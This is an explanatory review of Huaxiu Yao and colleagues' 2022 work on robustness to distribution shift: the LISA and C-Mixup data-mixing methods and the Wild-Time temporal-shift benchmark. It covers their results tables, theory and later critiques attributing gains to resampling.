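# Huaxiu Yao's work on robustness to distribution shift: LISA, C-Mixup and Wild-Time

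## What is distribution shift, and how does LISA train a model to withstand it?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is later tested or used on. Models often perform badly under it. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a standard image classifier to spot tumors in tissue slides from several hospitals. The classifier was right on 93.2% of new slides from those hospitals (in-distribution data) and on 70.3% of slides from a hospital not in its training data (out-of-distribution data).

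Huaxiu Yao earned a doctorate at Pennsylvania State University in 2021, worked as a postdoctoral researcher with Chelsea Finn at Stanford, and is now an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina, according to UNC Chapel Hill's page *Huaxiu Yao*. In 2022, Yao and colleagues published three papers on distribution shift. LISA and C-Mixup are training methods that blend chosen pairs of examples, and Wild-Time is a benchmark that trains models on past data and tests them on later data.

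All three start from the weaknesses of ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM). As Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, define it, ERM minimizes the average error over the training data:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input such as a photograph, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta$ is the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far the prediction is from the label. The model can learn to use any feature that lowers this average loss, even one that has little to do with what the label names.

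### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds that makes the problem easy to see. They pasted photographs of birds onto photographs of landscapes, and the model must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water. Only 184 show landbirds on water, and 56 show waterbirds on land.

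The *domain* is a known source or condition of an example, which here is the background. In other datasets it is the hospital, the camera or the year. A *group* is a combination of class and domain, so Waterbirds has four groups. Background and bird type agree in 95% of the training pictures. This is a *spurious correlation*, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. A model that relies on the background and ignores the bird will still have high average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group.

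Such a model can fail under two kinds of shift. In a *subpopulation shift*, the test data contain the same domains as the training data but in different proportions, as when waterbirds appear on land as often as on water. Researchers usually measure worst-group accuracy in this case. In a *domain shift*, the test data come from domains absent from the training data, such as birds photographed on city streets. Researchers then usually measure average performance over the new domains.

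A fairly direct remedy for subpopulation shift is GroupDRO, by Sagawa and colleagues, which minimizes the loss on the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss. A large network can drive its training loss to zero on every group, which makes the two objectives coincide. With early stopping to prevent this, GroupDRO reached 86.0% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds.

### Why penalties on the domain gave uneven results

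A more ambitious aim is an *invariant predictor*, a model whose rule for predicting the label stays the same across domains. Such a model might also withstand domain shift. Several well-known methods try to learn one by adding a penalty to the ERM objective.

CORAL, which *Deep CORAL* (2016) adapted to neural networks, penalizes differences between domains in the statistics of the model's internal features. V-REx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), penalizes the variance of the training loss across domains, which pushes the model toward equal loss in all of them. IRM, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), aims to learn features for which the same classifier is the best possible in every domain. Its practical version multiplies the model's output by a dummy factor $w = 1$ and penalizes the squared slope of each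 domain's loss with respect to $w$. If the slope is not zero, some other $w$ would give a lower loss, so the classifier is not the best one for that domain.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits colored red or green. The digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that uses only shape can be at most 75% accurate. Color matched the label in 80% of one training domain and 90% of the other, but in 10% of the test data. A model trained with ERM relied on color, and its accuracy was 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test data. With IRM, accuracy was 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test data.

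That success did not carry over reliably to less artificial data. In the WILDS experiments, IRM raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 56.0% to 66.3% on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which the domains are the demographic groups mentioned, and CORAL raised it to 65.6%. On Camelyon17, the tumor slides, accuracy was 70.3% with ERM, 64.2% with IRM and 59.5% with CORAL. On RxRx1, where the model identifies genetic treatments from images of cells, IRM lowered accuracy from 29.9% to 8.2%. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared ERM with eight methods built for new domains, under identical conditions, and found that ERM performed about as well as they did. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) notes that most such methods beat ERM on toy problems like colored digits but bring no significant gain on realistic ones.

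The reasons differ by method. Methods such as CORAL match feature distributions across domains, even when those distributions should differ. If one hospital sees more tumors than another, a good tumor feature should be distributed differently in the two. IRM struggles partly because it can need many training domains. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved for a linear model of the data that IRM finds the invariant predictor when there are more training domains than dimensions in which the domain-specific features vary. With fewer domains, its solution still relies on those features. In the nonlinear case, a model can nearly satisfy IRM's penalty on the training domains yet behave like an ERM model on distant ones. These results extend to variants such as V-REx. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) still describes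 IRM as generalizing poorly, in theory and in experiments.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, the LISA paper, that an unsuitable penalty can limit what the model can express or make the objective hard to optimize. Their RxRx1 results fit this argument. IRM scored only 9.9% even on in-distribution data, compared with 35.9% for ERM, so the penalty had damaged learning itself and not just its transfer to new batches of cells.

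### How LISA chooses and blends pairs

LISA (Learning Invariant Predictors with Selective Augmentation) uses no penalty and changes only the training examples. It builds on mixup, in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks on weighted averages of two examples and of their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

The mixing ratio $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and the labels are vectors with one entry per class, such as $[1, 0]$ and $[0, 1]$. "Vanilla" mixup picks pairs at random, which does little against a spurious correlation. In Waterbirds, 95% of the pictures follow the correlation, so both pictures follow it in about 90% of random pairs, and the blended background still predicts the blended label. In tests by Yao and colleagues, vanilla mixup scored 56.2% on the worst group in Waterbirds, while ERM scored 63.7%.

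LISA restricts the pairs by one of two rules. *Intra-label* LISA pairs examples of the same class from different domains. *Intra-domain* LISA pairs examples of different classes from the same domain. One training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a mixing ratio $\lambda$ from a Beta distribution. Yao and colleagues used Beta(2, 2), which favors values near one half.
2. Draw a batch of training examples.
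3. Choose a rule for the whole batch: intra-label with probability $p_{sel}$, otherwise intra-domain.
4. For each example in the batch, pick a random partner that meets the rule.
5. Blend each example and its label with those of its partner, using the formula above.
6. Update the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the blended batch.

Suppose intra-label LISA mixes two colored digits, a red 2 and a green 4, both of class $[1, 0]$, with $\lambda = 0.7$. The result is a bright red 2 with a dimmer green 4 laid over it. Its label is $0.7\,[1,0] + 0.3\,[1,0] = [1,0]$, the same as before. Over many such pairs, the mix of colors varies while the label stays the same, so color stops being a useful clue to the label.

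Intra-domain LISA can also mix two green digits of different classes, such as a 2 with label $[1, 0]$ and a 7 with label $[0, 1]$. The result might be a bright green 2 over a dimmer green 7, with label $[0.7, 0.3]$. The next batch may include an equally green picture with label $[0.4, 0.6]$, so the model can only use the shapes to predict the right label.

LISA needs domain labels only during training. The blending can take other forms. For most of the photographic datasets, Yao and colleagues used CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another. For text, they averaged a language model's internal representations, because words themselves can't be meaningfully averaged.

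They chose $p_{sel}$ by cross-validation, testing different values on held-out data. They used 0.5 for Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, and 1.0 for the other six datasets, which means those six used no intra-domain mixing. Their rule of thumb is that intra-domain mixing helps when domain and label are strongly correlated, and intra-label mixing helps when there are many domains or the correlation is weak. This is only a loose guide, because CivilComments has the strongest association between domain and label of all nine datasets (0.87 on their scale from 0 to 1) but uses only intra-label mixing. They attribute this to its eight domains.

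On Camelyon17, FMoW (satellite images) and RxRx1, LISA ignores the domain labels and mixes only examples of the same class, because this gave the best results. The measured link between domain and label in these datasets is weak, from 0.0004 on Camelyon17 to 0.11 on FMoW, so there was little spurious correlation for a cross-domain rule to break. The gains are slightly surprising, since Zhang and colleagues had found that mixing only inputs with equal labels did not bring the benefits of mixup, but they were measuring in-distribution accuracy.

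### Results on nine datasets

Yao and colleagues compared LISA with ERM and earlier methods on four datasets with subpopulation shift and five with domain shift. The table gives accuracy in percent, measured on the worst group for the four subpopulation-shift datasets and MetaShift, on average for Camelyon17 and RxRx1, in the worst region for FMoW, and for the reviewer at the 10th percentile for Amazon. Among the earlier methods, IB-IRM is a variant of IRM, Fish aligns the directions in which training on different domains changes the model's parameters, and DomainMix applies mixup to domains.

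| Dataset | Task | Domains | Pairs LISA mixed | ERM | Best rival | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 2 colors | both rules | 0.0 | 70.7 (IB-IRM) | 73.3 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | 2 backgrounds | both rules | 63.7 | 90.6 (GroupDRO) | 89.2 |
| CelebA | blond hair or not | 2 genders | both rules | 47.8 | 87.2 (GroupDRO) | 89.3 |
| CivilComments | toxic or not | 8 demographic identities | intra-label | 56.0 | 71.1 (Fish) | 72.6 |
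| Camelyon17 | tumor or not | 5 hospitals | same class | 70.3 | 74.7 (Fish) | 77.1 |
| FMoW | 62 building and land uses | years and regions | same class | 32.3 | 34.6 (Fish) | 35.5 |
| RxRx1 | 1,139 genetic treatments | 51 laboratory batches | same class | 29.9 | 30.8 (DomainMix) | 31.9 |
| Amazon | star rating of a review | reviewers | intra-label | 53.8 | 53.8 (IB-IRM) | 54.7 |
| MetaShift | cat or dog | backgrounds | intra-label | 52.1 | 52.3 (IB-IRM) | 54.2 |

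LISA came first on eight of the nine datasets and close behind GroupDRO on Waterbirds. Its results were also more consistent than GroupDRO's. GroupDRO scored 70.0% on CivilComments, a little below LISA, but only 23.0% on RxRx1, well below plain ERM. Colored MNIST left little room for improvement because Yao and colleagues also flipped a quarter of the labels, so a model that ignores color can score at most 75%.

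LISA improves greatly on ERM under subpopulation shift, but a much simpler method achieves most of the same improvement. Upweighting, which makes rare groups count for more in training, scored 88.0% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 69.2% on the worst group of CivilComments. LISA's training on these datasets drew a batch from every group, which also gives rare groups more than their natural share, and researchers later disputed whether this balancing or the blending produces the gains. LISA's average accuracy was also lower than ERM's, at 91.8% against 97.0% on Waterbirds and 89.2% against 92.2% on CivilComments.

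Under domain shift, LISA's leads over the best rival are small, between 0.9 and 2.4 points. Its largest gain over ERM is on Camelyon17, but the spread between training runs there is about as large as the gain. Over ten runs from different random starting points, ERM averaged 70.3% with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and LISA averaged 77.1% with a standard deviation of 6.5. Each average has a standard error of about two points, so the average improvement is probably real. But if the scores are normally distributed, a single LISA run would score below a single ERM run more than one time in five. The result also depends on the hospital. On a fourth hospital, also absent from the training data, which Yao and colleagues used for validation, LISA scored 81.8%, below ERM's 84.9% and lower than all but one of the other methods.

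The LISA paper used MetaShift to vary the size of the shift. The test images show cats and dogs on shelves. The training cats were on sofas and beds, while the training dogs came in four versions, ranging from dogs with cabinets and beds, the closest to the test dogs, to dogs with surfboards, the farthest. As the distance between training and test dogs rose from 0.44 to 0.71, 1.12 and 1.43, LISA's worst-group accuracy fell from 81.3% to 69.7%, 54.2% and 37.5%. Its lead over the best rival went from 1.2 points to 0.8, 1.9 and 3.3. The lead tended to grow with distance, though not at every step, and the test set has only 306 dogs and 235 cats, so 3.3 points is about ten pictures. At the largest distance, every method's worst-group accuracy was below the 50% expected from random guessing.

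The researchers also checked whether LISA's predictions had become less dependent on the domain. They trained a simple classifier to guess the domain from each model's raw outputs. On Colored MNIST, it guessed the color correctly 82.9% of the time from ERM's outputs, 69.4% from IRM's and 58.4% from LISA's, where 50% would be chance if the colors were equally common. On Waterbirds the reduction was modest, from 95.0% with ERM to 90.3% with LISA. Some of that accuracy is unavoidable where bird type and background are correlated in the data.

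LISA offers much less protection when the rarest group looks different in the test than in training. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) tested this kind of shift in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. When they rotated that group's digits in Colored MNIST by 90 degrees at test time only, LISA's worst-group accuracy was 42.9%, compared with 73.3% on the standard version. GroupDRO's was 65.9% on the rotated version. When the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test, LISA scored 79.1% and GroupDRO 91.7%. On CelebA, where the blond men wore glasses only in the test, both dropped to about 60%. LISA likely struggles with these shifts because blending fills in the space between training examples, and blending two upright digits never produces a rotated one.

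Yao and colleagues named two limitations of LISA. It needs partners with the same label, which are hard to find in tasks such as generative modeling or object detection, where the answer is a set of boxes around objects in an image. They also had no theoretical guarantee for the version that ignores domain labels, even though that version worked best on three of their five domain-shift datasets.

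## Do the gains come from the mixing, and does the idea carry over to numerical predictions?

LISA blends examples and also changes how often each one appears in training. Yao and colleagues attributed its gains to blending well-chosen pairs, but later researchers found that on several datasets most of the gain comes from the change in frequency.

### The evidence for mixing

To check whether any kind of mixing would be enough, Yao and colleagues compared LISA with vanilla mixup and with in-group mixup, which pairs examples of the same class and domain. They also tested each of these two methods combined with upweighting. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

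| Dataset | Vanilla mixup | Vanilla + upweighting | In-group mixup | In-group + upweighting | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3.1 | 71.8 | 24.0 | 71.6 | 73.3 |
| Waterbirds | 56.2 | 85.6 | 68.0 | 87.1 | 89.2 |
| CelebA | 46.4 | 88.0 | 58.3 | 87.8 | 89.3 |
| CivilComments | 67.2 | 66.1 | 69.2 | 69.3 | 72.6 |

LISA came first on all four datasets. On the first three, upweighting cuts its lead over the better rival from between 21 and 49 points to between 1.3 and 2.1. On CivilComments, the lead is about the same with or without upweighting, at just over three points.

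In another experiment, Yao and colleagues gave every group the same number of examples, which removes the spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, ERM then scored 88.1%, vanilla mixup 88.2% and LISA 87.1%. The researchers concluded that LISA's gains come from removing spurious correlations, not from having more data. That seems right, but balancing the data was enough to raise ERM from 63.7% to within about a point of LISA's original 89.2%.

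LISA's outputs also depended less on the domain by a second measure. For each class, the researchers measured how much the model's raw outputs differ between domains, using a divergence that is zero when the distributions are identical. On Waterbirds, it was 1.89 for ERM, 2.91 for vanilla mixup and 0.13 for LISA. The measure compares birds of the same type, so the correlation between bird and background in the data can't inflate it. However, the comparison included no model trained with upweighting or GroupDRO, so it can't separate the effect of blending from that of balancing.

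### What the theorem covers

Yao and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting, LISA has a smaller worst-group error than ERM and vanilla mixup, up to a sampling error that shrinks as the data grow. The setting has a linear classifier, two classes and two domains. The inputs in each of the four groups follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with the same spread in every group. The average difference between the classes is the same in both domains, so one invariant rule exists. The classes are equally common, as are the domains, and each of the two rare groups makes up less than a quarter of the data.

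The theorem also requires the spurious correlation to be strong, meaning that the direction separating the classes in the pooled data differs enough from the direction separating them within a domain. It further requires that the classes not be too far apart relative to the spread of the inputs. With the Beta(2, 2) mixing ratios that LISA uses, the overall class averages can be at most about 1.1 standard deviations apart, so the theorem covers only classes that overlap heavily. A second theorem gives a similar result for a new domain, under more conditions.

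The proof helps explain why the choice of pairs matters. In this setting, vanilla mixup with unlimited data produces the same classifier as ERM, because blending random pairs weakens every relationship in the data by the same factor. Intra-label LISA builds every example from both domains, so on average each class contains equal parts of the two, and the difference between the domains no longer contributes to the average difference between the classes. But a dataset with four equally sized groups has this property without any blending, and the theorem doesn't compare LISA with training on balanced data.

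### How choosing pairs rebalances the data

Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, argued that this balancing explains much of the improvement. The method draws the first example in each pair at random, but the pairing rule changes how often each example serves as the partner.

Consider intra-domain pairing on Waterbirds, where the partner has the same background but the other class. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 3,498 show landbirds on land. Each of these needs a waterbird on land as its partner, and there are only 56 of those. The same 56 pictures therefore supply 73% of all partners. Counting both members of each pair, their share of the draws is

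$$\frac{56 + 3{,}498}{2 \times 4{,}795} \approx 37\%$$

| Group | Pictures | Share in ordinary training | Share with intra-domain pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 37.1% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 12.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 12.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 37.1% |

Before the method blends any pictures, the two bird types are already equally common on each background, so the background no longer predicts the class.

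With two classes, pairing examples across classes always makes the two equally common in training. Teney and colleagues proved that with more classes, it moves their proportions closer to equal. Pairing across domains can have a similar effect, because it averages out differences in class proportions between domains. Resampling to balance the classes is a standard remedy for label shift, where class proportions differ between training and test data.

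To separate the two effects, Teney and colleagues picked pairs by each rule but put both examples into the training batch unblended. They then dropped half of the batch at random, so that its size matched that of the other methods. Any difference from ERM must then come from resampling. They ran this test on five datasets that had previously shown gains from selective mixup:

- On Waterbirds, the best selective mixup did about as well as plain resampling to equal groups, and no better. The researchers attributed its entire gain to resampling.
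- On CivilComments, the best pairing rule worked even better without blending, and no variant beat resampling to equal groups.
- On MIMIC-Readmission, hospital records from Wild-Time, balancing the classes and vanilla mixup each helped, and their separate effects accounted for the gain.
- On Wild-Time's arXiv dataset of paper titles, choosing pairs helped without blending, and vanilla mixup added a further gain.
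- On Yearbook, a set of school portraits from Wild-Time, balancing the classes helped. Blending examples of the same class helped too, and the combination of the two gave the best result.

For Waterbirds and CivilComments, the main results come from simple classifiers on top of a frozen network, and the network for CivilComments was smaller than the one in the LISA paper. The researchers got similar results when they trained the whole network, though on CivilComments they did this only once per method.

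Resampling should help only if the test data are more balanced than the training data, or are scored as though they were, as with worst-group accuracy. In Yearbook, the classes are more evenly balanced in the later portraits than in the earlier ones. When Teney and colleagues swapped the two periods, training on the later portraits and testing on the earlier ones, the methods that had improved accuracy on the original dataset reduced it. This is a serious practical limit, because someone deploying a model usually can't know in advance whether the classes will become more or less balanced.

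### What resampling does not explain

Pairing by class alone leaves the proportions unchanged. Each landbird is paired with a landbird, so landbirds are as common among the partners as among the first draws. This kind of pairing still clearly beat ERM on Yearbook, so that gain must come from the mixing.

Resampling can't explain LISA's gains on Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1, where it mixed examples of the same class regardless of domain. Teney and colleagues didn't test these datasets, but the comparisons by Yao and colleagues suggest that the choice of which examples to mix matters there. On RxRx1, vanilla mixup lowered accuracy from ERM's 29.9% to 26.5%, while same-class mixing raised it to 31.9%. On FMoW, vanilla mixup achieved part of the improvement, with 34.2% accuracy in the worst region against LISA's 35.5%. On Camelyon17, in-group mixup averaged 75.5% and LISA 77.1%, a gap much smaller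 than the spread between runs.

So the resampling explanation is strongest for the subpopulation shifts, where LISA's gains were largest, and weakest for the three domain-shift datasets with same-class mixing, where the gains were mostly small.

### LISA in a comparison of 20 methods

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets with subpopulation shift. They tried 16 random settings for each method on each dataset, kept the best, and reran it with three random seeds.

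For their main results, the researchers withheld the group labels because people often lack them in practice. LISA can't choose pairs across domains without knowing the domains, and its scores are identical to mixup's on every dataset. Both averaged 60.0% worst-group accuracy, against 59.9% for ERM. These figures describe mixup and are not a fair test of LISA.

The comparison is fairer in the runs where every method had the group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent on nine datasets. Reweighting is the same idea as upweighting.

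| Dataset | Task | ERM | Mixup | Reweighting | GroupDRO | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | bird type | 69.1 | 78.2 | 86.9 | 78.6 | 88.7 |
| CelebA | hair color | 62.6 | 57.8 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 86.5 |
| CivilComments | toxic or not | 63.7 | 66.1 | 72.5 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| MultiNLI | relation between two sentences | 66.8 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 76.0 | 73.3 |
| MetaShift | cat or dog | 82.6 | 81.0 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
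| NICO++ | 60 kinds of object | 37.6 | 42.7 | 41.9 | 37.8 | 42.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR | disease in chest X-rays | 68.9 | 68.1 | 71.6 | 74.4 | 70.4 |
| MIMICNotes | death, from clinical notes | 18.7 | 22.7 | 60.5 | 72.6 | 58.0 |
| CXRMultisite | pneumonia in chest X-rays | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 19.3 | 0.0 |

LISA beat ERM on eight of the nine datasets, but it beat reweighting on only four and GroupDRO on three. Its score on CivilComments was the highest of any method. On Waterbirds, DFR did better, with 91.0%. DFR trains a model with ERM and then retrains only its last layer on balanced data. All these scores are somewhat optimistic, because Yang and colleagues used the test data to select the best version of each model.

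On CelebA, better worst-group accuracy also came with lower precision, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. In the class where precision was lowest, Yang and colleagues measured 76.4% with ERM, 65.1% with LISA and 63.2% with reweighting.

These results fit the resampling explanation quite well. When group labels are available, LISA is competitive on subpopulation shift, but just giving rare groups more weight does about as well.

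### C-Mixup: choosing partners by their numbers

LISA's rules depend on whether two examples have the same class label. In regression, where the model predicts a number, two labels are seldom exactly equal. *C-Mixup* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore mixes examples with similar labels more often, rather than requiring the labels to be equal.

Vanilla mixup can produce badly wrong labels in regression. Suppose a model must predict the angle at which a car is turned. An equal blend of a car at 20 degrees and a car at 160 degrees shows two faint cars, but its label is 90 degrees, which describes neither. In classification, the label $[0.5, 0.5]$ would at least describe the two things in the picture. If the cars are instead at 20 and 24 degrees, the blend looks much like a single car at 22 degrees, so the averaged label is about right.

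For an example $i$ with label $y_i$, C-Mixup therefore picks the partner $j$ with probability

$$P(j \mid i) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(y_i - y_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly the probability falls as the labels move apart. Suppose the first example has label 10, the candidates have labels 11, 14 and 30, and $\sigma = 2$. The three weights are $e^{-1/8} \approx 0.88$, $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ and $e^{-50} \approx 0$. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 87%, 13% and 0%. With $\sigma = 10$, the probabilities are about 48%, 45% and 7%. A very large bandwidth turns C-Mixup into vanilla mixup. With a very small bandwidth, it blends only examples with nearly identical labels, and its results approach those of ERM.

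After choosing the partner, C-Mixup blends the inputs and labels as mixup does. It judges similarity by labels because distances between inputs are slow to compute and often misleading. In one example from the paper, two pairs of pictures were almost equally far apart in pixel values, but only one pair gave a sensible blend. On daily exchange rates, choosing partners by label distance gave an error of 0.0203, compared with 0.0212 for input distance and 0.0239 for standard mixup.

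C-Mixup needs no domain labels, even for distribution shift. Examples with similar numerical labels often come from different domains, and blending them averages out features that vary by domain. C-Mixup also probably does little to rebalance the training data. An example with a common label can be paired with many neighbors, but each of those neighbors has many other possible partners, so the example should be chosen about as often as one with a rare label. If so, resampling explains little of C-Mixup's gains.

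### C-Mixup's results and theory

Yao and colleagues reported that they improved on the best earlier method by an average of 6.56% on in-distribution data, 4.76% in adapting to new tasks from a few examples, and 5.82% under distribution shift. These are relative improvements, not percentage points.

C-Mixup's in-distribution gains varied a lot. Its error was about 14% lower than the best rival's on exchange rates but only about 1% lower on electricity use. On Airfoil, where the model predicts the noise from an aircraft wing section, the error was 2.901 with ERM, 3.730 with vanilla mixup and 2.717 with C-Mixup. Pairing examples at random made the model much worse than ERM, but pairing them by label made it better.

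One test of C-Mixup under distribution shift was PovertyMap, in which a model estimates wealth from satellite images of countries absent from the training data. In the worst domain, the correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.50 with ERM, 0.46 with vanilla mixup and 0.53 with C-Mixup. The average correlation was 0.81 with both C-Mixup and vanilla mixup, below the 0.83 with V-REx. On SkillCraft, which concerns the reaction times of video-game players, C-Mixup had a worst-domain error of 7.362, compared with 10.182 for ERM and 7.444 for V-REx.

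The theory offers limited support. Theorem 1 assumes that the label rises steadily with a weighted sum of a few features, and that the model receives those features with some noise. Under these assumptions, Yao and colleagues proved that, given enough data, C-Mixup has a smaller error than vanilla mixup and mixup by input distance for at least one distribution of the inputs. They didn't prove this for most distributions or for any particular dataset, and the theorem doesn't compare C-Mixup with ERM.

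A separate theorem addresses distribution shift in a linear model. It assumes training examples come in pairs from two domains, with nearly the same relevant features and opposite irrelevant ones. Blending such a pair with equal weights cancels the irrelevant features almost completely. The theorem shows how the method could work, but real data rarely come in such pairs.

Later researchers have used C-Mixup as a baseline for regression. In *Anchor Data Augmentation*, Schneider, Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz (2023) created new examples by shifting existing ones according to their clusters, and reported results competitive with C-Mixup's. In *RC-Mixup*, Hwang, Kim and Whang (2024) pointed out that C-Mixup treats every label as correct, so a wrong label leads it both to choose unsuitable partners and to spread the error into the blended examples. They combined C-Mixup with training methods that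 repeatedly filter out suspect examples, and the combination outperformed C-Mixup alone on data with noisy labels.

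## What did Wild-Time show about models tested on data from later years?

Most of the datasets in the LISA paper shift with place or condition, such as a different hospital or background. Models in use also face *temporal shift*, which is distribution shift over time. Hairstyles change, hospitals adopt new treatments, and research topics move between fields. For example, attacks on neural networks were once studied mainly in computer security and later became more common in machine learning. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) measured the effects of temporal shift using five datasets with dated examples.

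### The datasets and how the researchers chose them

Yao and colleagues set three rules for a dataset:

1. It must come from a real application, carry dates, and suit training on the past and testing on the future.
2. Performance must drop substantially between the training period and the later period.
3. The shift must be gradual, because a model has a better chance of extrapolating a trend than of foreseeing a sudden change.

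Wild-Time rejected two candidate datasets. In one, about how strongly drugs bind to their targets, performance fell abruptly in 2017. In the other, about rainfall, the shift was too small. A model trained on earlier months scored 46.1% on the later ones, and one trained on all months scored 47.6%.

The five remaining datasets give six tasks, because the hospital records serve for two.

| Task | Input | Prediction | Training years | Test years |
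|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | US high-school portraits | male or female | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 |
| FMoW-Time | satellite images | 62 building and land uses | 2002–2015 | 2016–2017 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | diagnosis and treatment codes | return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |
| MIMIC-Mortality | diagnosis and treatment codes | death in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |
| HuffPost | news headlines | 11 news categories | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 |
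| arXiv | titles of research papers | 172 subject categories | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 |

Wild-Time can't be used to estimate how much temporal shift hurts a typical model, because the second rule excluded datasets without a large drop. The choice of split date also favored large drops. Yao and colleagues tried dates that put between 40% and 80% of the data in the training period, and kept the one with the largest gap between ERM's accuracy in the two periods.

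### Two protocols, and time windows as domains

The main protocol, Eval-Fix, uses the single split shown in the table. The researchers report average and worst performance across the later periods. For comparison, they also measure in-distribution performance on held-out examples from the training years.

Eval-Stream is closer to how companies maintain models. The model trains on one period after another, and after each it faces a test on the next $K$ periods. If $R_{t,j}$ is the performance in period $j$ of the model as it stood after period $t$, the average over $T$ training periods is

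$$\text{Avg}_{\text{stream}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t}\sum_{j=t+1}^{t+K} R_{t,j}$$

$K$ is ten years for Yearbook, six for FMoW-Time and arXiv, and three for HuffPost. The hospital records give dates only in three-year blocks to protect patients' privacy, so the test for those records covers the next block.

CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO need training data divided into domains, but a stream of dated examples has no natural boundaries. Yao and colleagues therefore slid a window of $L$ periods along the $T$ periods of training data and treated each window as a domain, which gives $T-L+1$ domains. With data from 2010 to 2014 and a three-year window, the domains are 2010–2012, 2011–2013 and 2012–2014. They added "-T" to the names of the adapted methods, as in IRM-T.

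The windows usually helped a little. They raised IRM's accuracy on later data from 77.1% to 80.5% on Yearbook but lowered it from 71.7% to 70.2% on HuffPost. On FMoW-Time, windows that didn't overlap worked better, and GroupDRO-T's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 48.7%. LISA used no windows and mixed examples of the same class, whatever their dates.

### How far performance fell

The table shows ERM's results under Eval-Fix. All figures are accuracy in percent except those for MIMIC-Mortality, which are AUC because accuracy is misleading when few patients die. AUC is the chance that the model gives a random patient who died a higher risk score than a random patient who survived. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. The last column comes from a check in which ERM also trained on data from the later years.

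| Task | Training years | Later years | Later years, after training on all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| FMoW-Time | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| MIMIC-Mortality | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| HuffPost | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| arXiv | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

The average drop is 11.5 points, or about 15% in relative terms, but the abstract gives 20%. Yao and colleagues report two sets of results for FMoW-Time. The FMoW-Time figures above come from the appendix, while the main text reports a larger drop, from 60.9% to 52.0%. Using that drop raises the average only to 12.3 points, or 16%. The dates for FMoW-Time also conflict, since the example counts in the appendix imply training on 2002–2012 and testing on 2013–2017.

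Nothing in the appendix explains the 20%, which may be left over from an earlier version. A workshop version, Yao's *Wild-Time* (2022), covered seven datasets and reported an average drop of 21%. The conference's listing for *Wild-Time* also describes seven datasets and mentions drug discovery. On the drug-binding data, which the researchers later removed, the correlation between predicted and true binding strength was 0.72 after training on all years and 0.36 after training on the past alone. Including this dataset would have raised the average drop.

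### Why performance fell

The last column of the table suggests that the loss wasn't mainly due to later examples being harder. If it were, even a model that had seen the later years would do badly, but training on all years recovered at least three quarters of the loss on five of the six tasks. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the test set contains every example from the later years, and Yao and colleagues don't mention removing the ones that the model had trained on.

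MIMIC-Readmission is the exception, since training on all years made the model worse. Teney and colleagues also found that ERM did worse on this task than always predicting the more common of the two classes. That class makes up 78.2% of the training data and 66.5% of the later data, while ERM scored 73.0% and 61.3%. They concluded that the network was unsuitable and that measuring accuracy had hidden its failure, so they used AUC and a much simpler model in their own tests.

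ERM's accuracy fell by 11.7 points between the two periods, and so did the accuracy of a rule that always gives the same answer. That rule uses nothing about patients that could go out of date. ERM's drop on this task could therefore come entirely from label shift, so it isn't evidence that what the model learned about patients became obsolete.

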